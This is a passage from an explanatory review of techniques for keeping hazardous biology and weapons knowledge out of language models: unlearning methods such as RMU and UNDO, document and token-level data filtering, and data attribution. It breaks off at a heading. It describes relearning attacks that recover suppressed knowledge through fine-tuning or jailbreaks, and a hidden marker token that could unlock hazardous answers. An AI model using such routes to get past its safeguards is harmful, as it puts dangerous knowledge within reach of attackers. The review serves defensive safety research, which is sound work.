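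The birthdays were an exception. RMU again failed to remove them, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, about what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the dates. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, making them easier to erase. This is tentative, because they had only one set of questions about fine-tuned facts. Researchers often test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model, and those tests may make a method look far more robust than it would be on knowledge learned in pretraining.

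A failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. A method that hid each fact in its own part of the network could pass the test, because recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model of this kind. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but the attack soon brought it back to 83 per cent. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't be applied to skills such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure, which don't divide into separate questions.

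Other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with hand-written jailbreaks, reworded questions and fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and concludes that the unlearning is mostly shallow.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better target for the model's outputs would remove the knowledge that these methods leave behind. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, so that its predictions would be an ideal target. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the second model's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

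When both models were fine-tuned on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the one that had never seen Korean. A third model, which had been trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, was about as slow as the second. The same happened with arithmetic. The three models had nearly the same outputs before this fine-tuning, so the difference must lie in the weights they started from. This is probably the best argument that unlearning by fine-tuning tends to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, because it doesn't depend on the faults of any particular method.

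It also suggests a remedy, distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only what the teacher's predictions reveal, and not any other knowledge the teacher still holds. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. In every case the student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness still depends on the quality of the teacher. RMU's poor result on arithmetic carried over to its student, which was less robust than the others.

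Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them, and then repairs the damage by distillation:

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *αβN*

Here *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, and *β* sets its strength. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in RMU.) The old weights are unchanged at *α* = 0 and completely gone at *α* = 1. In between, a higher *α* makes the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes more training. An *α* of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At 0.6, UNDO resisted 500 steps of relearning better than representation noising and another method designed to withstand fine-tuning.

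At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The real saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each step of distillation requires running the teacher as well as training the student. Running a model takes very roughly a third as much compute as a training step on the same text, so for a teacher and student of equal size the true figure might be between 80 and 107 per cent. The developer has also already used compute to train the original model. Someone who had not yet trained anything would use less by filtering first, if good filtering were possible. Distillation makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to cut running costs, because unlearning beforehand adds little compute.

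The evidence is much better for toy problems than for hazardous knowledge. Korean and English are easy to tell apart, and half of the training text belonged to the forget domain. Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, by applying UNDO after unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity topics with MaxEnt or RMU. They shrank the weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. Under seven kinds of relearning attack, the treated models regained their WMDP scores more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning.

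They also did 4.88 per cent worse on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability, so the clear advantage UNDO had on the toy problems disappeared. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation, and expect developers with more compute and the original training data to do better. They may well be right, but they did not test this. They also did not have a version of Gemma trained on filtered text, which would have shown how much knowledge remained after UNDO.

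### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

UNDO uses additional compute to make unlearning last. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) claims "durable resistance against adversarial relearning" from a method that needs far less compute. The method's main purpose is to preserve useful knowledge that is close to the hazardous knowledge.

The method uses pairs of questions, one harmless and one hazardous, on the same subject. The developer runs the harmless questions through the model and records the activations entering certain layers. Most of their variation usually lies along a small number of directions. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the directions that account for 95 per cent of it, and these become the columns of a matrix *V*. In the layers that Ronchetti chose to edit, they took up only 8 per cent of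 the available dimensions on average. The matrix

*P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ

(*I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing) then strips those directions out of any activation *h*. The developer trains a LoRA adapter to make the model worse at predicting hazardous text, and places *P* in front of it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new weights are

*W*′ = *W* + *BAP*

For an activation that lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* = 0, so *W*′*h* = *Wh* and the edit has no effect. A second version calculates the edit directly from the model's activations on hazardous text, without training. Both edits merge into the existing weights, so the model takes no more compute to run.

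The method takes very little compute. The training version used 100 updates on 800 passages, each cut to 128 tokens, or about 100,000 tokens in total. Ronchetti tried it on four models with 3 to 4 billion weights each, with cybersecurity as the domain to be forgotten.

For the relearning test, Ronchetti fine-tuned one of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B, for 100 steps on 200 new passages of hazardous text. An ordinary adapter without *P* lost half its effect within 30 steps. Neither version of Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning showed any recovery in accuracy during the run. But unlearning had barely lowered accuracy to begin with. The training version reduced it from 49.3 per cent to 48.2 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a difference of about 23 questions out of 1,987. The margin of error on one such score is about 2 points. Because the model had so little accuracy to regain, the lack of recovery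 is very weak evidence of durability. Ronchetti acknowledges that the margin is narrow and that longer attacks on more models are needed.

The training version did make Qwen3.5-4B less willing to answer, cutting its compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. That effect seems to depend on refusals the model had already learned, since SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused beforehand, kept complying. The same treatment did cut Granite-4.2-3B's cybersecurity score from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent, so the guarantee for protected directions evidently didn't extend to general knowledge. The reported accuracy of nearly 100 per cent on harmless questions doesn't show that the answers stayed good, because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as correct.

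Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and leaves the underlying facts in place. It is therefore a low-compute form of suppression. How it compares with RMU is unknown, because Ronchetti did not test RMU or any other published unlearning method alongside it.

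## Filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining data

Unlearning tends to leave hazardous knowledge in the weights. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge by deleting hazardous documents before training. The hard part is deciding which ones to delete. A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so a program has to sort them. The program will delete some harmless documents and keep some hazardous ones, and researchers call these errors label noise.

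### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two fractions describe how well a filter sorts documents:

precision = (hazardous documents removed) / (all documents removed)

recall = (hazardous documents removed) / (all hazardous documents)

Low precision means that the filter throws away a lot of harmless text (false positives). Low recall means that it leaves a lot of hazardous text in (false negatives). Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that deleted the entire corpus would have perfect recall. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

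F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is 1 for a perfect filter and is pulled towards the lower of the two figures.

Most classifiers give each document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes everything above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Thresholds from different classifiers, such as O'Brien and colleagues' 0.0105 and Chen and colleagues' 0.939, aren't comparable because the classifiers could give the same document very different scores.

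Precision also depends on how common hazardous documents are. If they make up a share *h* of the corpus, and the filter removes a share *r* of them and a share *f* of the harmless documents, then

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Suppose a filter flags 96 per cent of hazardous documents (*r* = 0.96) and 4 per cent of harmless ones (*f* = 0.04). On a test set where half the documents are hazardous, its precision is 96 per cent. In a corpus where 1 per cent are hazardous, its precision is 0.0096 / (0.0096 + 0.0396), or about 20 per cent. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but the corpus has 99 harmless documents for every hazardous one. A filter that does very well on a balanced test set can therefore delete more harmless documents than hazardous ones when a developer runs it on web data.

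### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, give the most detailed public account of a filter for biology. They wanted to remove what they call proxy knowledge, the harmless biology that WMDP tests because it is closely related to hazardous knowledge. They built a two-stage filter, starting from the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected as forget text for WMDP and 66,360 papers on general biology.

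1. To make a blocklist, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers. The model then went through the terms again and dropped any that it judged irrelevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. A program searches every document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This is a simple text search that needs no AI chips, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
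3. A classifier reads the documents that are left. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and it learned from 198,184 labelled examples.
4. The classifier scores long documents in chunks. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 ordinary web pages that the blocklist had flagged.

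The filter has two main versions. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main pretraining phase and 9.36 per cent in the annealing phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase, but in the annealing phase it keeps flagged documents that the classifier labels harmless. It removed 4.96 per cent of the documents in that phase. The two versions differ only in the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

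Applying both filtering stages to all the data took only 0.83 per cent as many operations as training the model. Most of that went on preparation, such as rewriting the papers, and running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25 per cent. Filtering took a larger share of machine time, probably because the chips were running far below full speed. It used 80 chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered data for many models.

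O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on each version of the data. They replaced the deleted text, partly by repeating some of what remained, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the results before any attack.

| Filter | WMDP biology, shortcut-resistant | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
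|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The general tests are MMLU, two tests of common sense (PIQA and HellaSwag), and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The strong filter reduced the model's accuracy on the fill-in questions to chance. On the shortcut-resistant questions, the filtered models kept between 50 and 58 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, so "near-random" fairly describes only the fill-in results. The results don't establish which filter removes more, because each did better on one test, and with around 1,000 questions per test, a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, did slightly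 better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on fill-in ones. The two methods differ more once an attacker starts fine-tuning.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge as a slight regression, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter appears to have improved the average benchmark score, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1 per cent. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and removing virology papers is unlikely to improve that ability. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9 per cent on LAMBADA rather than 47.1, so much of the gain may be noise.

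### Six ways of scoring CBRN text

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues, whose filter covered all four CBRN domains, began by comparing six ways to score a document:

- *A fine-tuned classifier.* They trained a small language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- *A prompted classifier.* They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, a written description of harmful CBRN content (a "constitution") and asked it to flag documents that matched.
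- *Holdout loss with a fine-tuned model.* They trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any text that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.
- *Holdout loss with a prompted model.* Here the canary model saw harmful documents in its prompt instead of training on them.
- *FastText.* This very cheap classifier looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and ignores the order of the text beyond that.
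- *Named entities.* A program counted how densely a document mentioned items on a list of names that called for extra caution. This was the cheapest method of all.

For the two holdout methods, the score of a document *d* amounts to

score(*d*) = (ordinary model's loss on *d*) − (canary model's loss on *d*)

The subtraction corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. A page of repetitive boilerplate has a low loss under both models, so its score stays near zero. A document on a subject that only the canary model was trained on gets a high score.

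Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. For the harmless half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful half, a version of the same model without refusal training answered WMDP questions. On this synthetic test set, the prompted classifier came first with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. (They left the named-entity method out of this comparison because it was only meant to catch some kinds of harm.)

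Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier instead. They tried it alone, alongside the list of named entities, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. For each arrangement, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

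The fine-tuned classifier worked best alone. Adding the named entities made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained them. Filtering with the classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.939, produced the 2.9-point drop in WMDP accuracy described earlier.

They checked five kinds of harmless ability. For mathematics, science and general knowledge they used test questions, and for prose and code they used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. To put perplexity on a scale where 1 means no change and higher is better, they calculated

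score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering) / (perplexity without filtering)

so a 5 per cent rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.95. Across the thresholds they tried, the filter did not seem to harm prose, code, general knowledge (MMLU) or natural science. The mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. At 0.939 none of the five fell significantly.

This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding, but the evidence is weaker. The drop in hazardous knowledge was small, and Chen and colleagues describe their model's size only as "medium". They also don't report what share of the data the filter removed, so it is hard to tell whether the filter was unusually precise or just removed very little.

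### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

When Chen and colleagues added the prompted classifier as a second step, filtering stopped working. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had scored highest on the synthetic test.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test to predict which classifier will do well. They also suspect that the line between harmful and harmless text is too subtle to capture in a short description, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

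The first explanation is very plausible given how the test set was made. Every document was a model's answer to an exam question and dealt with a single topic. The harmful ones answered questions written to probe dangerous subjects, while the harmless ones answered ordinary science questions. Telling these apart is much easier than judging a long review article with two relevant paragraphs, or a forum thread that moves into toxicology partway through. The gap between F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 was small anyway, and a gap on easier material is weak evidence of which classifier is better at the hard cases.

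The two-step arrangement may also have contributed. Such a filter usually deletes a document only if it fails both checks. If Chen and colleagues' filter worked this way, the second step could only restore documents that the first had flagged. A prompted classifier that was too lenient with technical papers, for instance, would have restored the text that a model learns the most from. Chen and colleagues did not report testing the prompted classifier as a filter by itself, so the experiment doesn't prove that it would have failed alone.

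The slight rise in WMDP accuracy could be measurement error, since the unfiltered model was already close to chance. More importantly, the combined filter did not lower accuracy. A developer who had chosen a filter by its F1 score on synthetic text would have had to train a model on the filtered data to find this out.

### How much harmless text the blocklist removes

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on 30,330 labelled documents, including some of the web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. Proxy knowledge appeared in 10,809 of the documents, and the blocklist flagged about 10,600 of those, a recall of 98 per cent. But even on this test set, about 13,500 of the roughly 24,100 documents it flagged were harmless, which gives a precision of 44 per cent.

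On the real corpus the proportion was probably much worse, because more than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, and a far smaller share of the web does. The labelled web pages give a better estimate. The blocklist had flagged all 74,865 of them, and Llama 3.3 70B classified 8,538 (11 per cent) as containing proxy knowledge. Even that figure may be too high, because the model was instructed to count borderline cases as hazardous.

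The main pretraining phase used about 410 million documents. The blocklist removed 8.42 per cent of them, or 34.5 million. The harmless share of that depends on which precision is right:

| Precision | Documents with proxy knowledge | Harmless documents removed | Harmless documents lost for each correct removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (test set) | 15.2 million | 19.3 million | 1.3 |
| 11% (flagged web pages) | 3.9 million | 30.6 million | 7.8 |

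At an average of about 1,200 tokens each, 30.6 million documents would contain about 37 billion tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms.

The classifier can keep many of these documents in the data, depending on its threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so they set theirs at 0.0105, and the filter still removed about 5 per cent of the annealing data. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5. That filter removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, close to the 0.96 per cent of the corpus that 3.9 million documents represent. The agreement suggests that a much narrower filter is possible, though it isn't independent evidence, because the classifier learned partly from the same Llama labels. O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained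 with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their comparison of filtered models, so how much proxy knowledge it learned remains an open question.

The weak filter removed some odd documents in the annealing phase. The random examples that O'Brien and colleagues print include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Discussion of the pandemic was a common cause of mistakes. Translation exercises may have been another, because the classifier was trained only on English text. Both the blocklist and the classifier flagged these documents, so some of the mistaken removals come from the classifier's low threshold rather than the crude blocklist.

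O'Brien and colleagues filtered out around a tenth of the pretraining data with little effect on most tests, which led them to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. This seems right for general ability, because the web contains many articles about subjects like basketball and oil prices, and a model doesn't need any particular one.

Both teams could replace the text they deleted, though. A developer who already uses nearly all the good text available may not be able to, especially for scientific papers, and would then have to repeat text or train on less. Neither experiment measures how much this would hurt the model's performance.

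### What a small miss rate leaves behind

A recall of 98 per cent sounds safe, but the remaining 2 per cent can be a lot of text. The amount that gets through is

tokens missed = (tokens in the corpus) × (hazardous share) × (1 − recall)

For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and a recall of 98 per cent:

- if 1 per cent of the text is hazardous, 2 billion tokens get through
- if 0.1 per cent is hazardous, 200 million get through
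- if 0.01 per cent is hazardous, 20 million get through.

O'Brien and colleagues later attacked their own models using WMDP papers totalling roughly 150 million tokens. At a hazardous share of 0.1 per cent, the documents missed by the filter would still contain more relevant text than that attack used. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because an attacker trains the model only on relevant papers, whereas the missed documents would be scattered through trillions of tokens of other text and might be the ones that mention the subject only in passing.

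If O'Brien and colleagues' own corpus contained about 4 million documents with proxy knowledge, a 2 per cent miss rate would have left around 80,000, more than three times the number of papers in the WMDP collection. The models still scored at or near chance on the fill-in questions, so they can't have learned much from the documents the filter missed. But these were small models that saw most documents only once. A larger model generally learns more from the same text, and the number of missed documents grows with the corpus unless recall improves. A filter that works well enough for 550 billion tokens may therefore miss too much in a corpus of 10 trillion.

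The 98 per cent figure is uncertain because the test favoured the blocklist in two ways. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so it could not miss any of them. The remaining hazardous documents were WMDP papers, from the same collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of them. When O'Brien and colleagues had a model turn papers into lectures and articles, they told it to keep the technical terminology, which the blocklist searches for. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the blocklist misses hazardous knowledge on an ordinary web page, in plain language or under an unfamiliar name.

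O'Brien and colleagues took their web text from an English-language corpus, but the largest models are trained on many languages. An English blocklist would also miss most of the terms in a virology paper written in Chinese or Russian. A developer could translate the list and train the classifier on more languages, though this would take some extra work.

Checking recall properly would mean labelling a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. Because hazardous documents are rare, the sample has to be large. If one in 5,000 of the kept documents were hazardous, a reviewer would need to read 50,000 to find about ten. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training data because labelling so much text is difficult. Instead, they inferred from the large drop in WMDP scores that recall must be high enough. That is a reasonable inference for the topics WMDP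 covers, but it can't reveal hazardous knowledge outside them.

### The effect on useful biology

False positives matter more when they all fall in one field. A random sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "vertebrate cells" and "bioinformatics", and a document with any two such terms is either sent to the classifier or removed outright. The strong filter would probably remove a medical student's notes on how vaccines work.

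Leaving out the web pages, the blocklist flagged about 6,900 of the 12,884 harmless documents in the labelled test set, or more than half. This estimate follows from its precision of 58 per cent and recall of 98 per cent on this part of the set, which also had 9,782 documents with proxy knowledge. The harmless documents were mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them, but they also included texts on subjects like economics and law, which rarely use terms like "memory B cells". The rate for biology alone was therefore probably higher, even though Li and colleagues had already used keywords to keep the biology papers away from the topics that WMDP tests.

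The classifier reduced this problem but did not solve it. In the annealing phase it restored nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, but those it still removed include a study of hepatitis B patients, a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, and an article on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. Most of the deletions were scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had scored highest, which raised WMDP scores less than training on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. Even these documents were therefore a fairly poor source of the knowledge they were trying to remove.

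However, the measured damage to biology is small. O'Brien and colleagues report only minor effects on general abilities, including high-school and college biology. Chen and colleagues saw no significant drop in natural science at their chosen threshold, but it dropped most when the filter was too aggressive, as one would expect if hazardous and useful knowledge are entangled.

However, these tests are a poor guide to what a working biologist would lose. School and college questions cover facts that appear in thousands of textbooks, websites and encyclopaedia articles, so a filter can delete a large part of the research literature without affecting the answers. O'Brien and colleagues' biology score also leaves out virology and medical genetics, the subjects that filtering is most likely to harm. The models were also too weak to have much advanced knowledge to lose. An unfiltered model that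 scores 45 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, would not have helped a virologist much, whereas a frontier model might.

Mistakes in a filter are also expensive to correct. If a filter deletes too much immunology, the developer has to restore the documents and repeat at least part of the training run, whereas a classifier that blocks too many biologists can be adjusted the same day. The pretraining runs for O'Brien and colleagues' small models came under a $476,000 computing contract, and a frontier model costs far more to train. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test filters on small models first, although these tests may not show which parts of advanced biology a large model would miss.

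## Filtering single tokens, and training against unwanted text

A filter that deletes whole documents handles partly hazardous texts poorly. A long review of vaccine research might contain one paragraph on making a virus more transmissible, and the filter has to either delete the whole review or keep that paragraph. Keeping it is risky because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and the model learned some basic French.

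Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter tokens instead of documents. They measured how medicine, their test subject, was spread through a corpus of educational web pages. Their document classifier labelled 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents would lose the other half. It would also leave a lot of medical text in the corpus, because more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37 per cent of all documents.

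### Labelling tokens cheaply

No large collection of text with the medical tokens marked was available, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled the tokens in three steps.

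1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded the unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
2. A program marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were 4 standard deviations or more above their average. One feature was not enough, because some general health features also respond to biochemistry.
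3. The program then marked any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", for example, the aim is to mark the whole phrase and not just the last word.

Running a model with 9 billion weights over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines the activations of two small language models, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. Using both directions helps because the words that show whether "virus" refers to disease or computer security may come after it. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' document classifier, scored 0.812 on the same task.

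### Hiding a token or leaving it out of the loss

Once the classifier has marked the tokens, the developer can filter them in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The loss on a passage becomes

loss = −(*m*₁ ln *p*₁ + *m*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *m*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

where *m* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

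Masking keeps sentences intact, which makes the remaining tokens easier to learn from. But the model can still use a medical word to predict the ordinary words after it, and may learn something about what the medical word means. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) relied on this effect in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued the training of a model with a billion weights on text that included toxic Reddit posts, and masked the toxic sentences. The resulting model's activations separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than those of a model trained normally on the same posts, and the model wrote less toxic text. This effect is useful for content moderation, but with weapons text it would let the model learn what the filter is meant to keep out, which is a good reason to prefer removal.

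### Results on medicine

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring. The forget domain included clinical knowledge, virology and immunology. The rest of biology was the part of the retain domain closest to it.

The comparison of the two kinds of filter used models with 521 million weights, trained on data from which each filter had removed between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology. Token filtering therefore preserved more knowledge of biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

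Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction of compute was about 1/30.

The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because Rathi and Radford probably had to extend the baseline curve beyond the models they had trained. They trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. An ordinary model with 1/7,000 of the compute would therefore have about 22 million weights, well below the smallest size in their main experiments. This uncertainty is unlikely to change the ranking of token and document filtering, because the gap between them is so wide.

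Comparing models by loss also favours token filtering, since the method acts directly on the loss, so the researchers tested the largest models with questions too. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered the scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. In free answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded, the models with token filtering were correct far less often than the unfiltered one (the paper gives the factor as both 10 and 20). Document filtering reduced correct answers less. Asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model answered that contaminated food was a cause, though it named the wrong bacteria. A model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media contribute to it.

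Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, the effect was about ten times weaker. They also warn that filtering, which has so far worked better on larger models, could become less effective as models grow, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Imperfect labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels before filtering. The first few extra errors did the most harm.

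A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more tokens, because a large enough model can still learn the retain domain from what is left. This worked in models of up to 521 million weights, but the more aggressive filters raised the loss on everything, including the retain domain, so the developer needs extra compute to make up for a bad classifier.

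Random flips are a mild test, however, because real mistakes tend to cluster. A classifier that doesn't recognise a particular laboratory technique may miss every passage about it, leaving those passages in the training data even though the average error rate is low.

Fine-grained labels may also be hard to get for weapons knowledge, since a public autoencoder might not have suitable features. Rathi and Radford instead had Claude label whole sentences or documents, with every token inheriting the label, and the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse as a filter. A token classifier trained on a much weaker classifier's labels also became more accurate than the weaker one, while a document classifier trained in the same way became less accurate. In these experiments, the models doing the labelling were far more capable than the models in training, an advantage that frontier developers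 lack.

### Responding to questions in the removed domain

A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject may still answer questions about it, possibly with nonsense, when its developer would prefer a refusal. A model plausibly needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise when to refuse, and earlier work on toxic language found that removing toxic text made models harder to train to do this.

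Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

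Their explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has practised predicting from words it hasn't. Toxic language is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words in a bad context. They also confirmed a limit that this explanation implies, finding that small models with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, though they could tell either from non-medical text. A model filtered for virology might therefore learn to refuse virology questions in general, but struggle to refuse those about weapons while still answering those about vaccines.

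Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that existing methods suppress too much harmless expertise, and propose keeping the hazardous text. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token during further pretraining. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent, as it is in normal use. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous questions was about 18 per cent, and the models kept 93 per cent of the MMLU performance of ordinary instruction-trained models. The method is designed to suppress hazardous answers that the model has learned, so anyone with the weights who discovered the token could presumably use it to get them.

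### Finding the tokens that teach the most

Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but these aren't always the tokens from which a model learns medicine. Data attribution tries to measure directly how training data affects what a model learns. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a software library for data attribution and use it to trace biology knowledge to single tokens.

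The method they used, called MAGIC, gives every training token a weight *w*, so that the training loss is

*w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + … + *w*ₙℓₙ

where ℓ is the loss on each token and every *w* is 1. It trains the model, then works backwards through the whole run to calculate how the final loss on a set of test questions would change if each weight changed slightly:

score of token *i* = −∂(test loss) / ∂*w*ᵢ

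A high score means that the token helped the model answer the questions.

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent of them from the WMDP papers. They scored each token by its effect on the shortcut-resistant WMDP biology questions, dropped the highest-scoring 10 per cent, and trained again. This raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped a random 10 per cent, so the scores identified influential tokens.

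The effect was small. A rise of 0.062 in loss means the probability of the correct answer fell by about 6 per cent on average. Quirke and colleagues also didn't compare the scores with a classifier's choice of tokens, which is the comparison a developer would need. MAGIC has to work back through a complete training run, which would take a great deal of computation for a pretraining corpus. Methods that need less computation are much less accurate. When Quirke and colleagues retrained a small model 400 times to check the predictions, MAGIC's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for the other three methods.

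### DETER

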